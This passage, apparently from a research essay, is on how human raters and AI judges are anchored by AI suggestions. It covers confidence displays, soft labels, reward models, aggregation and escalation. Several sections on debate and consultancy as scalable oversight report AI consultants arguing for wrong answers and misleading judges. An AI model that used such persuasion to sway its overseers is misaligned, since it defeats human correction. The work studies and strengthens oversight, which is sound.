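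In the first experiment, 80 people estimated 12 house prices, saw an AI's price range for each, and could then revise their estimates. Each range extended between 3% and 90% either side of its middle. Half the participants learned that the uncertainty came from the data and half that it came from the AI's lack of knowledge. The wider the range, the less people moved towards its middle. Among people in the data group whose first estimate was outside the range, the fitted weight of advice fell from about 0.87 for the narrowest range to 0.57 for the widest. The kind of uncertainty made no significant difference. Relying less on wide ranges was sensible, because the researchers had placed the middles of wider ranges further from the true price.

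In a second experiment, with another 80 people, some saw a separate level for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Separating the two kinds did not significantly change the average weight, which was 0.45, compared with 0.48 for people who saw only the overall range. Among those who saw both levels, the average weight was 0.88 when both were very low. When both were very high, the average was 0.18 and the median was zero, so at least half of the answers did not move towards the AI's. An exploratory analysis found that people rejected highly uncertain advice outright more often when they saw the two kinds separately.

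Everyone in these experiments saw a range, so the results don't show whether a range works better than a single number. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 people, mostly on sports results. Participants made a forecast, saw an advisor's best guess with or without a confidence interval, and in most studies chose which of the two forecasts to submit. They chose the advisor's about three percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, so the interval made bad advice slightly more persuasive too.

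A full distribution can have a similar effect. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 190 people to estimate monthly rents before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Some saw only the number, and others also saw a distribution around it. The final estimates of those who saw a distribution were on average $49 closer to the AI's number, even though some of the distributions were very wide or had two peaks with almost no probability at the predicted rent. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they revised their estimates, so part of the $49 could come from chance differences in their first estimates.

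Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may treat an admission of uncertainty as a sign of competence, and that a range may convince someone their own estimate is unreasonable if it falls outside the range. Either explanation could be consistent with the pattern in Holstein and colleagues' results, since a range might add credibility in general while a very wide one removes it.

Showing people an AI's uncertainty can improve their accuracy if the uncertainty figures are reliable. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave people AI predictions about, for example, whether a student would pass a class. People who also saw a calibrated probability made slightly more accurate decisions than people who saw only the prediction, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. A second experiment, with 600 people, found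 no benefit from showing a distribution instead of a single probability. The researchers used the correct answers to make sure the uncertainty figures were reliable, which a developer can't do for new material.

Showing people an AI's confidence can make their answers worse when the confidence figures are unreliable. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people classified distorted photographs and then saw advice from one of three AIs. Some saw only the AI's top choice, while others saw shading that showed its confidence in each of the 16 categories. With the most accurate AI, the shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the least accurate AI, whose confidence figures were also the least reliable, it lowered those odds by 23% and made people more likely to change their first answer.

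Developers should therefore show raters the AI's confidence only if they have checked that figure on similar items. Even then, the DeepMind raters' behaviour suggests that people may not discount a suggestion enough when the AI's confidence is low.

### Showing two opposed arguments

If an AI suggestion biases raters, a second one arguing the opposite might cancel out the bias. This is the idea behind *debate*, a form of scalable oversight in which two AIs defend different answers and a person judges between them. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version by showing raters two complete outputs from the fact-checker, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

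The raters did not do significantly worse than unassisted people when the AI's own label was wrong, so the opposed arguments seemed to prevent over-reliance. But the arguments didn't help when the label was right. The raters' overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of the ten groups. The difference from unassisted raters could be chance, but raters who saw search results and quotes were significantly more accurate, at 73.3%.

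This was not a strong test of debate in general. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides, and neither output replied to the other. The debate display also had twice as much text as the next longest one, so many raters may have ignored it. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate helps mainly when the AIs have information that the judge lacks. A rater who can search the web needs debate less.

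Presenting both sides equally also discards information. If the fact-checker returns "accurate" in 60% of its runs and "inaccurate" in 40%, the rater sees one argument for each and can't tell which answer was more common, so removing the single anchor also removes the AI's best guess.

### Which changes could work alongside distributions?

All of these alternatives can be combined with asking for a distribution, and some would fit with it well. Search results and quotes give the rater something to base probabilities on without supplying a number to copy. Opposed arguments also suit a probability, since the rater can divide 100% between the two sides. Some studies of debate have collected judges' answers this way. Showing the AI's own distribution is the riskiest combination, because a rater could copy it.

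Routing could make it unnecessary to show the rater the AI's label. If the rater of the bridge sentence reports 75% without seeing the label, the developer can calculate the combined answer of 66%, provided the rater is well calibrated and the AI didn't use the same evidence. But the rater then has no chance to find something they missed by reading the AI's reasons.

To keep that chance, the developer could ask for a probability, show the AI's label and reasons, and then ask again. The two replies would measure the AI's influence on that rater directly. If the AI says "inaccurate", the calculation is

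odds before / odds after = a / (1 − a)

where *a* is the accuracy that the rater has in effect attributed to the AI. Suppose the rater moves from 75% to 60%. The odds fall from 3 to 1.5, the ratio is 2, and *a* is about 67%. That is somewhat too much trust in an AI that is right 60.5% of the time. Two verdicts would have hidden this change.

For a quality score, a histogram from before the rater sees the AI's score of 80 and another from after would show whether the rater moved towards 80 and whether they became more certain. The developer could use the first histogram where it needs an independent judgment and the second where it needs the best available answer.

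This design also has problems. People sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice, as they might have done in the pathology study. Giving a probability first could also make raters more attached to their own answer, since in Hu and Simmons's experiments, drawing a distribution slightly raised people's confidence. The developer might then measure a smaller effect than the label has on raters who see it from the start.

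Randomly assigning overseers to three groups would separate these effects. The first group would give a distribution, see the AI's label and reasons, and then give another. The second would give two distributions without seeing any AI output. The third would see the label and reasons from the start and give one distribution. Comparing the first two groups' revisions would show the influence of the AI's output, and comparing the final distributions of the first and third would show whether answering first changes people's final answers. Repeating the experiment with verdicts would show whether the form of the reply matters when the timing is the same. For that comparison, everyone would need to give a probability at the end so that the final answers are on the same scale.

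## What can training and evaluation do with distributions?

A developer can combine several raters' probabilities, train a model on them, or use them to pick out items for a second look. All three make use of the raters' doubt, which verdicts would have hidden. But none of them removes an error that all the raters took from the same AI suggestion, and one way of combining the probabilities multiplies it.

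### Combining several raters' answers

Suppose two raters put 55% on "accurate" for the bridge sentence. A third rater, who found the opening date in the city's archive, puts 5%. The result depends heavily on how the developer combines the three answers:

| Method | Combined answer |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Accurate" |
| Median probability | 55% |
| Average probability | 38% |
| Multiplied odds | 7% |

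For the last row, the developer converts the probabilities to odds (1.22, 1.22 and 0.05), multiplies them to get about 0.08, and converts the result back to a probability. This is the right method if the raters had no initial leaning, found separate evidence and judged it well. But if the first two had read the same web page, multiplying would count that page twice, and a rater who rashly answered 0% would decide the result whatever the others said. Averaging avoids both problems, but the average can never be more extreme than the most extreme answer, even when many people have found independent support for the same conclusion. The median protects against a single careless answer, but here it gives no weight to the only rater who found good evidence.

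In the earlier example, five raters with separate evidence for "accurate" all reported 35% after seeing the AI's "inaccurate" label. Multiplying their odds gave 4% instead of the justified 98%, because this counted the label five times. Averaging their reports gives 35%, which counts the label only once but also counts the five separate pieces of evidence as one.

The general pattern is clearest in log odds, where multiplying odds becomes adding. Suppose each rater's log odds are off by a shared error *s*, which comes from the AI's suggestion, and a personal error *e*. For *n* raters:

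error of the average = s + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

error of the sum = n × s + (e₁ + … + eₙ)

Averaging raters' scores reduces their individual errors but not an error they all share. Suppose an AI's suggestion raises every rater's quality score by 8 points, and each rater also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 12 points. Averaging 16 raters cuts the standard deviation of their combined individual error to 3 points, but the suggestion still biases the average upward by 8.

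Another option is to keep verdicts but give confident raters more weight. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of a study with 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. When the researchers grouped the answers, majority votes after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, and confidence-weighted votes were right 65.3% of the time. The percentages imply about 72 groups, so the difference amounts to two groups.

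### Doubt and disagreement

Ten raters who are each 60% sure have the same average as ten who are certain but split six to four. If the developer has each rater's probability, a standard identity separates doubt from disagreement. Writing *p* for one rater's probability and *p̄* for the average:

p̄ × (1 − p̄) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p

The left side measures the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the raters' own doubt, and the second is their disagreement. The 0.24 is all doubt for the ten unsure raters and all disagreement for the ten certain ones. For the raters who answered 55%, 55% and 5%, the total is also about 0.24, of which 0.18 is doubt and 0.06 is disagreement.

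Shared uncertainty and confident disagreement call for different responses. Raters who are all unsure may need more time or better sources. If raters are certain of opposite answers, the instructions may be unclear, or one side may have seen something the other missed.

An AI's suggestions can reduce disagreement among annotators without making them more accurate. In the tagging experiment, annotators agreed unanimously far more often when they saw GPT-4's tags highlighted. A developer who judged difficulty by disagreement would conclude that the excerpts had become easier. The annotators' confidence may not reveal the problem either, since those who saw suggestions were also more confident.

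### Training a classifier on soft labels

A *soft label* gives a probability for each class, such as 60% "accurate" and 40% "inaccurate". Developers usually train classifiers by minimising *cross-entropy*, which works with soft labels as well as verdicts:

cross-entropy = −(sum over classes of label's probability × ln(model's probability))

With a verdict, one class has a probability of 1 and the others have 0, so only the model's probability for that class matters. This is how the loss changes with the model's answer:

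| Model's probability of "accurate" | Loss if the label is "accurate" | Loss if the label is 60% "accurate" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Suppose raters are 60% sure that each of a thousand similar sentences is accurate, and they write "accurate" every time. A model trained on these verdicts will become nearly certain about such sentences, although none of the raters was, because its loss keeps falling as the probability it assigns to "accurate" approaches 100%. If the raters' 60% is used as a soft label instead, the loss is lowest when the model also assigns 60%.

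The best-known attempt to collect soft labels from individuals is *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, the 2022 study in which annotators gave percentages for one or two likely labels and ruled out impossible ones. Averaging about six such replies per photograph produced models that performed about as well as models trained on the votes of about 51 people. The advantage was largest when only one annotator was available per image. (Each reply took much longer, however, which reduces the saving.)

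Naming a second possible answer may give most of the benefit, and the percentages may have added little. The researchers also trained models on labels that ignored the stated percentages and split the probability evenly between each annotator's top two choices. Cross-entropy on new images was 1.300 with the even split and 1.281 with the full replies on one set of test labels, and 2.448 against 2.355 on another. They conclude that the probabilities helped, but both differences are smaller than the margins of error. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) similarly adds one extra piece of information to each verdict, partly because people find it hard to assign accurate probabilities.

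Soft labels can also appear to help only because collecting more opinions corrects wrong labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* separates the effect of soft labels from the effect of these corrections. The researchers trained some models on the full spread of annotators' "yes", "no" and "unsure" answers about images of digits, and others on only the most popular new answer, so both groups benefited from the corrections. On images that annotators disagreed about, soft labels usually still improved accuracy, by up to about five percentage points for real handwriting. The researchers consider better calibration on difficult images the larger benefit.

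They also tried two ways of counting "unsure". If an annotator says "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, giving both answers full weight produces a 50–50 label, while counting "unsure" as half produces 67–33. The choice of weight made little consistent difference to accuracy, so recording that someone considered 9 possible may matter more than recording how likely they thought it was.

Other research uses only disagreement among annotators. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* trained classifiers on the full spread of annotators' votes for tasks such as judging politeness. Compared with training on the majority label, this reduced a standard measure of the gap between the models' probabilities and the spread of votes by 13% to 32%, depending on the dataset. (The abstract gives 32% as the average, but the results show a reduction that large on only one of the three datasets.) Accuracy rose from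 51.8% to 55.3% on one dataset and did not clearly change on the other two. Matching the spread of votes is useful for ambiguous questions but not for factual ones like the bridge sentence.

### Training a reward model

The reward model in RLHF gives each response a score *r*. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

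P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the label is only "A", the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores for A and B grows. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that preferences of 51% and 99% become the same label. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log odds of the preference, which is 0.04 for 51%, 0.41 for 60% and 4.6 for 99%. The chatbot then gains little reward for choosing A over B when raters could hardly tell them apart.

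*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gets its soft labels from the share of annotators who preferred a response. (The "anchors" in its title are rough quality labels for training, not suggestions shown to annotators.) *ResponseRank* (2025) infers how strong a preference is from signals such as how long the annotator took to answer, which avoids having to ask. But if an AI's label is on the screen, a fast answer could mean either that the annotator was sure or that they copied the label. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ordinary comparisons instead of soft labels, but trains a reward model that gives a probability for each possible rating.

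Training can go wrong when developers mistake raters' doubt for disagreement between them. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models to reflect the split in annotators' preferences. If 60% of annotators prefer response A, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. Developers can then use each reward model to train a separate version of the chatbot. This makes sense when people have different tastes. But suppose the soft label means that every rater is 60% sure A is the factually correct response. Reward models with 40% of the weight would then favour B, and developers could end up training some versions of the chatbot to prefer B, even though no rater would want it if it were false.

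A model trained on soft labels learns the AI's influence on the rater along with the rater's doubt. If a rater would have given the bridge sentence a 75% chance of being accurate but reports 35% after seeing the AI's label, the model learns 35%. This error is less extreme than learning from the verdict "inaccurate", because the soft label still leaves some probability on "accurate". But if the same AI influences thousands of labels, the model will still learn the AI's mistakes as if they were human opinions.

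### What probability reports reveal in debates

If raters report probabilities, a developer can check whether the raters are calibrated. Debate experiments have collected such reports for several years. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single advisor argues for one answer, which is right half the time. This setup resembles the situation of an overseer who sees one AI's suggestion and explanation.

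Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story they hadn't read. Debaters and consultants had read the story and could reveal short quotations from it. The judge gave a probability for each answer every round and decided when to stop. Judges competed on a leaderboard, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who answered "50%" immediately would score −1.

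| | Accuracy | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Consultancy with a person | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

In the last three rows, the judges were right at least 74% of the time but scored worse than someone who answered 50% without reading anything. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the loss, and most of the rest comes from judges being confident when they were wrong. For example, a judge who is right 80% of the time scores −0.92 before the penalty by always saying 95%, but −0.72 by always saying 80%. Recording only verdicts would have hidden this problem. Even in debates between people, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

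These judges had good conditions for giving honest, careful probabilities because they could see how each answer would score and learned the truth after every session. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer still misled them 40% of the time, so reporting probabilities clearly didn't make them immune to a persuasive advisor. The experiment can't show whether it helped a little, because no group gave verdicts instead.

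Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found something similar with GPT-4o as the debater or consultant. They asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of these sessions. The average Brier score was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence reports scored worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

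Debate has also outperformed consultancy in other experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy. They were also more accurate at every threshold the researchers used to discard the least confident judgments. In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after consultancy. The debate group's low starting accuracy may have been partly bad luck, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Still, the pattern suggests that hearing the opposing case helps a judge more than reporting a probability does.

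### Sending doubtful answers to someone else

A developer can accept confident judgments and *escalate* the rest, for example to an expert. For a yes/no question, the developer might escalate any judgment with a probability between 30% and 70%. For a quality score, they might escalate any reply whose 80% interval is wider than 40 points. The histogram in the running example has an 80% interval of about 63 points, so that reply would go to the expert.

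Carro and colleagues tested the idea by keeping only judgments above a confidence threshold. After debate, 61.3% of all judgments were right. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time but made up only 27.6% of the total. The judgments below the threshold must therefore have been right about 56% of the time. If experts who are right 95% of the time took over all of these, overall accuracy would be about 89%. But the experts would have to make nearly three quarters of the judgments, and a quarter of the rest would still be wrong.

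Confidence predicted accuracy somewhat in that study but hardly at all in Hu and Simmons's experiments, so a developer should test an escalation rule on items with known answers before relying on it.

An AI's suggestion can also stop people from escalating items that need it. Suppose a rater would put 60% on the bridge sentence without help, which is in the range for escalation. After seeing "inaccurate" from an AI they believe to be 85% accurate, they report 21%, and the sentence never reaches an expert. If the AI is right only 60% of the time on such sentences, they should have reported 50%, and an expert should have looked at it. This is another reason to ask for a probability before showing the AI's label.

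### AI judges are pulled by earlier scores too

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, often with an earlier score for the same work in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included this information. The drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but only 0.03 for one Llama model. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

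The effect also appeared with real labels. An AI classifier had put 222 of a company's messages in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 chose the right category for 21.6% of them when it saw only the message and for 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. It classified 167 other messages correctly without help, but when it was shown a deliberately wrong label for each, it switched to that label 17 times.

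Kapetanovic and colleagues then looked at the probabilities behind a score. Before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible one. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 initially put 93% on a score beginning with "5" and 7% on one beginning with "4". After it saw the earlier score, it put nearly 100% on "4". The distribution had shifted and narrowed, so a developer reading the probabilities instead of the score would have found the same shift and no sign of doubt. The result was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, which suggests that the model reacted to the presence of the extra information rather than the size of the number. However, the researchers chose this text because the effect on it was strong, and two larger Llama models showed little or no change in a similar test.

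Telling GPT-4.1 to reason step by step or to ignore the earlier score did not reduce the drop in its score on the one text where the researchers tried these instructions. With step-by-step reasoning, the drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. On the company's messages, the instruction to ignore the earlier score prevented the average loss of accuracy, so its value seems to depend on the task.

AI judges can also influence each other. Carro and colleagues had groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, with each copy reporting its confidence. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority.

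### Intervals and panels for AI judges

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculate an interval around an AI judge's score using *conformal prediction*. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Collect items, say 99 of them, that both the AI and people have scored.
2. Calculate how far the AI's score was from the human score on each one.
3. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest, say 1.2 points.
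4. For a new item, report the AI's score plus or minus 1.2.

The interval will contain the human score at least 90% of the time, as long as the new items resemble the earlier ones. The researchers tested more elaborate versions that use the model's probabilities for each rating and vary the interval's width from item to item. With one of these, GPT-4o mini's intervals for the factual consistency of summaries averaged 1.15 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5. For coherence they averaged 2.87 points, which rules out little. The middle of the interval tended to be closer to the human score than the AI judge's original score was. Showing the judge the interval and asking it to score again did not reliably help.

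This method measures how far the AI judge's scores are from people's scores, but it doesn't change how the AI judges. If the AI judge starts seeing earlier scores that it didn't see during calibration, the guarantee no longer holds. If it also saw them during calibration, the intervals will widen to allow for the extra error, but the scores will be just as biased. The intervals will be too narrow if the people who provide the human scores have seen the AI's scores.

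Using several AI judges is another way to get a spread of opinion. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had four models from different companies rule on 378 actions in a scripted wargame and took the median. The gap between the most and least generous judges was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with whether the panel's ruling led to a different outcome from the rulebook's. A different outcome isn't necessarily a mistake, so this doesn't show that the gap is useless for finding errors. The judges could also say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

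Epstein also compared single judges that started from the rulebook's difficulty rating with judges that set their own. Those that set their own followed the player's claimed odds less closely, but they were also less consistent. When the same judge ruled again on the same actions, 14% to 16% of outcomes changed, compared with 3% to 6% for judges that started from the rulebook. An anchor can make a judge more consistent, so consistency is poor evidence that a judge is independent.

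None of these studies shows that asking an AI judge for a distribution reduces anchoring on an earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked a judge for a single score and read its probabilities, Sheng and colleagues did not test anchoring, and Epstein changed how much freedom the judges had. A simpler remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt. Unlike a person, an AI judge can also score the same item again with no memory of the first attempt, so a developer can run it with and without the earlier score and measure the anchoring directly.

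## What does it cost to collect distributions?

Asking for a distribution adds little to the cost of slow rating tasks but can more than double the cost of quick ones. Raters also need training, and someone still has to turn their probabilities into decisions.

### How long a reply takes

If a verdict takes *v* seconds and a distribution adds *d*, the same budget buys fewer judgments:

share of judgments lost = d / (v + d)

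Jain and colleagues' raters completed 25.2 sentences per hour in the first wave of experiments, 14.2 in the second and 13.0 in the third. Each rater's first hour also included a short tutorial. At the second wave's rate, a sentence takes about 254 seconds, so adding 30 seconds per sentence would cut output by 11%. If the task took 20 seconds, adding 30 seconds would cut output by 60%.

The 30 seconds is an assumption, but in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, people took a median of 32 seconds to give each soft label. In an earlier project, people who only picked a label for the same photographs took about 1.8 seconds, so the soft label added about 30 seconds.

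People can give a single probability much faster than a distribution. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, had 470 online workers mark four factual statements as true or false, then later use a slider to say how likely each was to be true. They took about 8 seconds per statement with the slider. American respondents in a study by Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues took an average of 183 seconds to describe their inflation forecast using ten bins, and 167 seconds to give a median and quartiles through either/or questions.

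| Extra reply | Added seconds | Output lost on a 254-second task | Output lost on a 20-second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | 8 | 3% | 29% |
| Soft label with up to two percentages | 30 | 11% | 60% |
| Median and quartiles | 167 | 40% | 89% |
| Ten typed bins | 183 | 42% | 90% |

The figures in the last two rows are probably far too high for experienced raters. The survey respondents were answering an unfamiliar question once, and their times include thinking about inflation as well as filling in the form. A rater who has just spent four minutes researching a sentence has already done most of the thinking.

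The developer should also count any time that an AI's suggestion saves. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators took an average of 190 seconds to label ambiguous videos without help and 146 seconds when an AI had already filled in labels. If asking for a distribution added 30 seconds to the assisted task, that task would still be quicker than giving an unassisted verdict. But some of the 44 seconds saved may be time that people would otherwise have spent forming their own opinion. In the DeepMind study, every kind of AI assistance made raters slower, so a developer can't assume that hiding the AI's label will slow raters down.

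### When fewer distributions beat more verdicts

Suppose half the raters find good evidence about a sentence and are right 90% of the time, while the others find weak evidence and are right 60% of the time. Their average accuracy is 75%, as in the first DeepMind wave. Suppose also that they work independently, haven't seen the AI's label, and know how good their evidence is, so they report 90% or 60% confidence in their answer. The developer can take a majority vote or multiply the odds, breaking ties at random:

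| Raters per sentence | Accuracy with verdicts | Accuracy with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 93.9% |

On the 254-second task, the money for five verdicts would buy four distributions that each take 30 seconds longer, with a little left over. The four distributions do better, scoring 91.4% against 89.6%. On the 20-second task, the money for five verdicts would buy only two distributions, and the verdicts do much better. A probability that adds only 8 seconds would roughly break even on this task, because the developer could afford three or four of them.

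These results depend heavily on raters knowing when their evidence is weak. If their stated confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, four distributions are no more accurate than four verdicts, and accuracy falls to 84.4%. Confidence was nearly unrelated to accuracy in most of Hu and Simmons's experiments. If the raters have all seen the same AI label, neither format removes the error they share, so it might be better to spend the money on raters who haven't seen the label.

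In the image-labelling study *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, the six replies per photograph did about as well as 51 votes, but they took about 192 seconds in total, compared with about 92 for the votes. The researchers acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage once they count annotators' time. It makes more sense when suitable people are scarce, for example if only a few doctors can judge an image.

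Quick votes are now a serious alternative to distributions for simple tasks. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), collecting 11 responses about an object took 16.5 to 21.1 seconds in total, depending on the dataset, which is less time than a single soft label took in the earlier study. However, votes measure disagreement between people and don't show how unsure each person is.

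### Training raters to use probabilities

Many people need help with percentages before their replies are useful. Burdea and Woon explained what each part of a 0–100 scale meant and then asked participants five questions about it, allowing two attempts at each. 43% of participants got every question right the first time, and about a third failed both attempts on at least one question. On a separate test of basic probability, such as the chance of rolling an even number, 18% got none of the six questions right.

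These skills mattered when participants gave probabilities for events with known odds. Among attentive, numerate college graduates on a flat fee, an estimated 87% of answers were exactly right. The estimate was about 43 percentage points lower for otherwise similar people who did badly on the probability test. So a developer may gain more by choosing or training numerate raters than by improving the form, but 54% of the participants were in the low-numeracy group.

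Drawing a histogram also takes practice. Holm and colleagues made participants answer questions about averages and histograms, then copy a histogram with the drawing tool. The median score was 99 out of 100, but the bottom tenth scored 40 or less. Of the 891 people who started the experiment, 159 left before the end. Everyone had to practise drawing, including those who stated an average first, so we can't tell from the experiment whether histograms made people leave. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues' US survey gave different formats to different groups of about 2,000 people each, and 40 people dropped out with bins and 30 with either/or questions.

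Even after training, raters may use the numbers differently. One rater's "80%" may be right 80% of the time and another's only 65%. To tell these raters apart, a developer would need each of them to say "80%" on about 50 hidden sentences with known answers. At 254 seconds each, those sentences take three and a half hours per rater and produce no new labels.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews research in which annotators' stated confidence was usually reliable and made combined labels more accurate. But it also warns that unskilled annotators tend to overestimate their ability. A developer who gives confident annotators more weight without testing them could therefore favour some of the worst.

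Rounding matters less, except near certainty. A rater who believes 62% but reports 60% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0004. But rounding 98% up to 100% turns odds of 49 to 1 into infinite odds, which is another reason to cap replies at 99%.

Fatigue is harder to plan for, because most of these experiments lasted minutes and a rating job can last months. *Minority Reports* (2025) models the chance that an annotator will disagree with the majority, based on the image's ambiguity, the annotator's identity and how many hours they have worked without a break. A developer could use the same approach to check whether raters' histograms become less accurate or more uniform late in a shift.

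### Do complicated payments help?

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if raters understand it or believe what they are told about it. Burdea and Woon compared a flat fee with two such rules. One, the *binarized scoring rule*, was a lottery version of the Brier score. After the participant gave the probability that a statement was true, the computer drew two random numbers from 0 to 100. If the statement was true, the participant won 40 cents if their probability was at least as high as at least one of the numbers. If it was false, they won 40 cents if their probability was lower than at least one of them.

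The other rule used a single random number. Participants whose stated probability was at least that high won the prize if the statement was true. Participants whose stated probability was lower entered a lottery with the random number as their percentage chance of winning.

| | Flat fee | Two random numbers | One random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read and be tested on the payment | 66 seconds | 161 seconds | 156 seconds |
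| Questions about the payment answered correctly first time | 72% | 73% | 47% |
| Difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Average error on known probabilities | 11.3 points | 11.3 points | 12.8 points |

The differences in average error could easily be due to chance. The payment questions had to differ between groups, so the second row is only a rough comparison. The extra set-up time matters for short jobs. Explaining the probability scale took about two minutes, and explaining the payment with two random numbers took almost three more. Raters in the second DeepMind wave judged about 36 sentences each, so the two explanations together would add nearly 8 seconds per sentence, as much as the slider itself adds. For permanent raters, the added time per sentence would be negligible.

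The payment with two random numbers seemed to make people try harder. On the factual statements, people paid this way answered exactly 50% about 8.5 percentage points less often than people paid a flat fee, and they were about 9 points more likely to be on the right side of 50%. This suggests that some of the flat-fee group's 50% answers came from not bothering to think.

But explaining the incentives in too much detail can make people less truthful. When Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, gave people transparent information about the binarized scoring rule, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the figures on the incentives. In the published version, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) report that the false answers tended towards the middle of the scale.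 When people chose directly between the possible payoffs, most didn't pick the one that was best for them in theory. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular incentives of this kind discourage honest reports.

In light of the 2020 results, Burdea and Woon explained how the draws worked but gave little numerical detail, and told participants that reporting their beliefs accurately would maximise their chance of a bonus. This seems the best approach for a developer who wants to pay for accuracy. The developer would tell raters that honesty is their best strategy and show them one or two examples of what the percentages mean, without making them study a table of payoffs.

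Answers that shift towards 50% could also make anchoring look weaker than it is. Suppose raters who believe the AI is 85% accurate would honestly put 94% on "accurate" after one label and 35% after the other. If the payment leads them to report a number halfway between their belief and 50%, they will say about 72% and 42%. The gap between the groups halves, and the formula for the AI's implied accuracy gives about 65% instead of 85%, even though the label has influenced their beliefs just as much. An experiment on distributions and anchoring should therefore pay both groups the same way and check the payment method on questions with known probabilities.

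### Turning a distribution into a decision

Someone who has to approve, block or release an AI's output can't do so 60% of the way. If the developer knows how costly each mistake would be, the threshold follows:

approve if p > cost of wrong approval / (cost of wrong approval + cost of wrong rejection)

If publishing a false sentence is nine times as bad as blocking a true one, the developer should publish only when *p*, the probability that the output is acceptable, is above 90%. A rater who gives the bridge sentence 60% would probably have called it "accurate", but the developer should hold it back. When raters give verdicts, each has to guess how cautious to be, and their guesses may differ.

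To decide which answers to release based on a quality score, the developer has to choose a minimum score and a required probability of reaching it. The developer might release answers that have at least an 80% chance of scoring above 40. The answer in the running example would just qualify, since its histogram puts 30%, 30% and 20% on the top three ranges. If the minimum were 60, the answer would fail because the histogram puts only 50% above that score.

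The developer can apply these rules without going back to the rater. Asking "So, do you approve?" after the rater has given a distribution may let the AI's suggestion influence the answer again. In the hotel-price experiment, the anchor regained some of its influence after a similar follow-up question. The risk is an inference for approvals of AI output, but calculating the decision from the recorded distribution avoids it and takes little effort.

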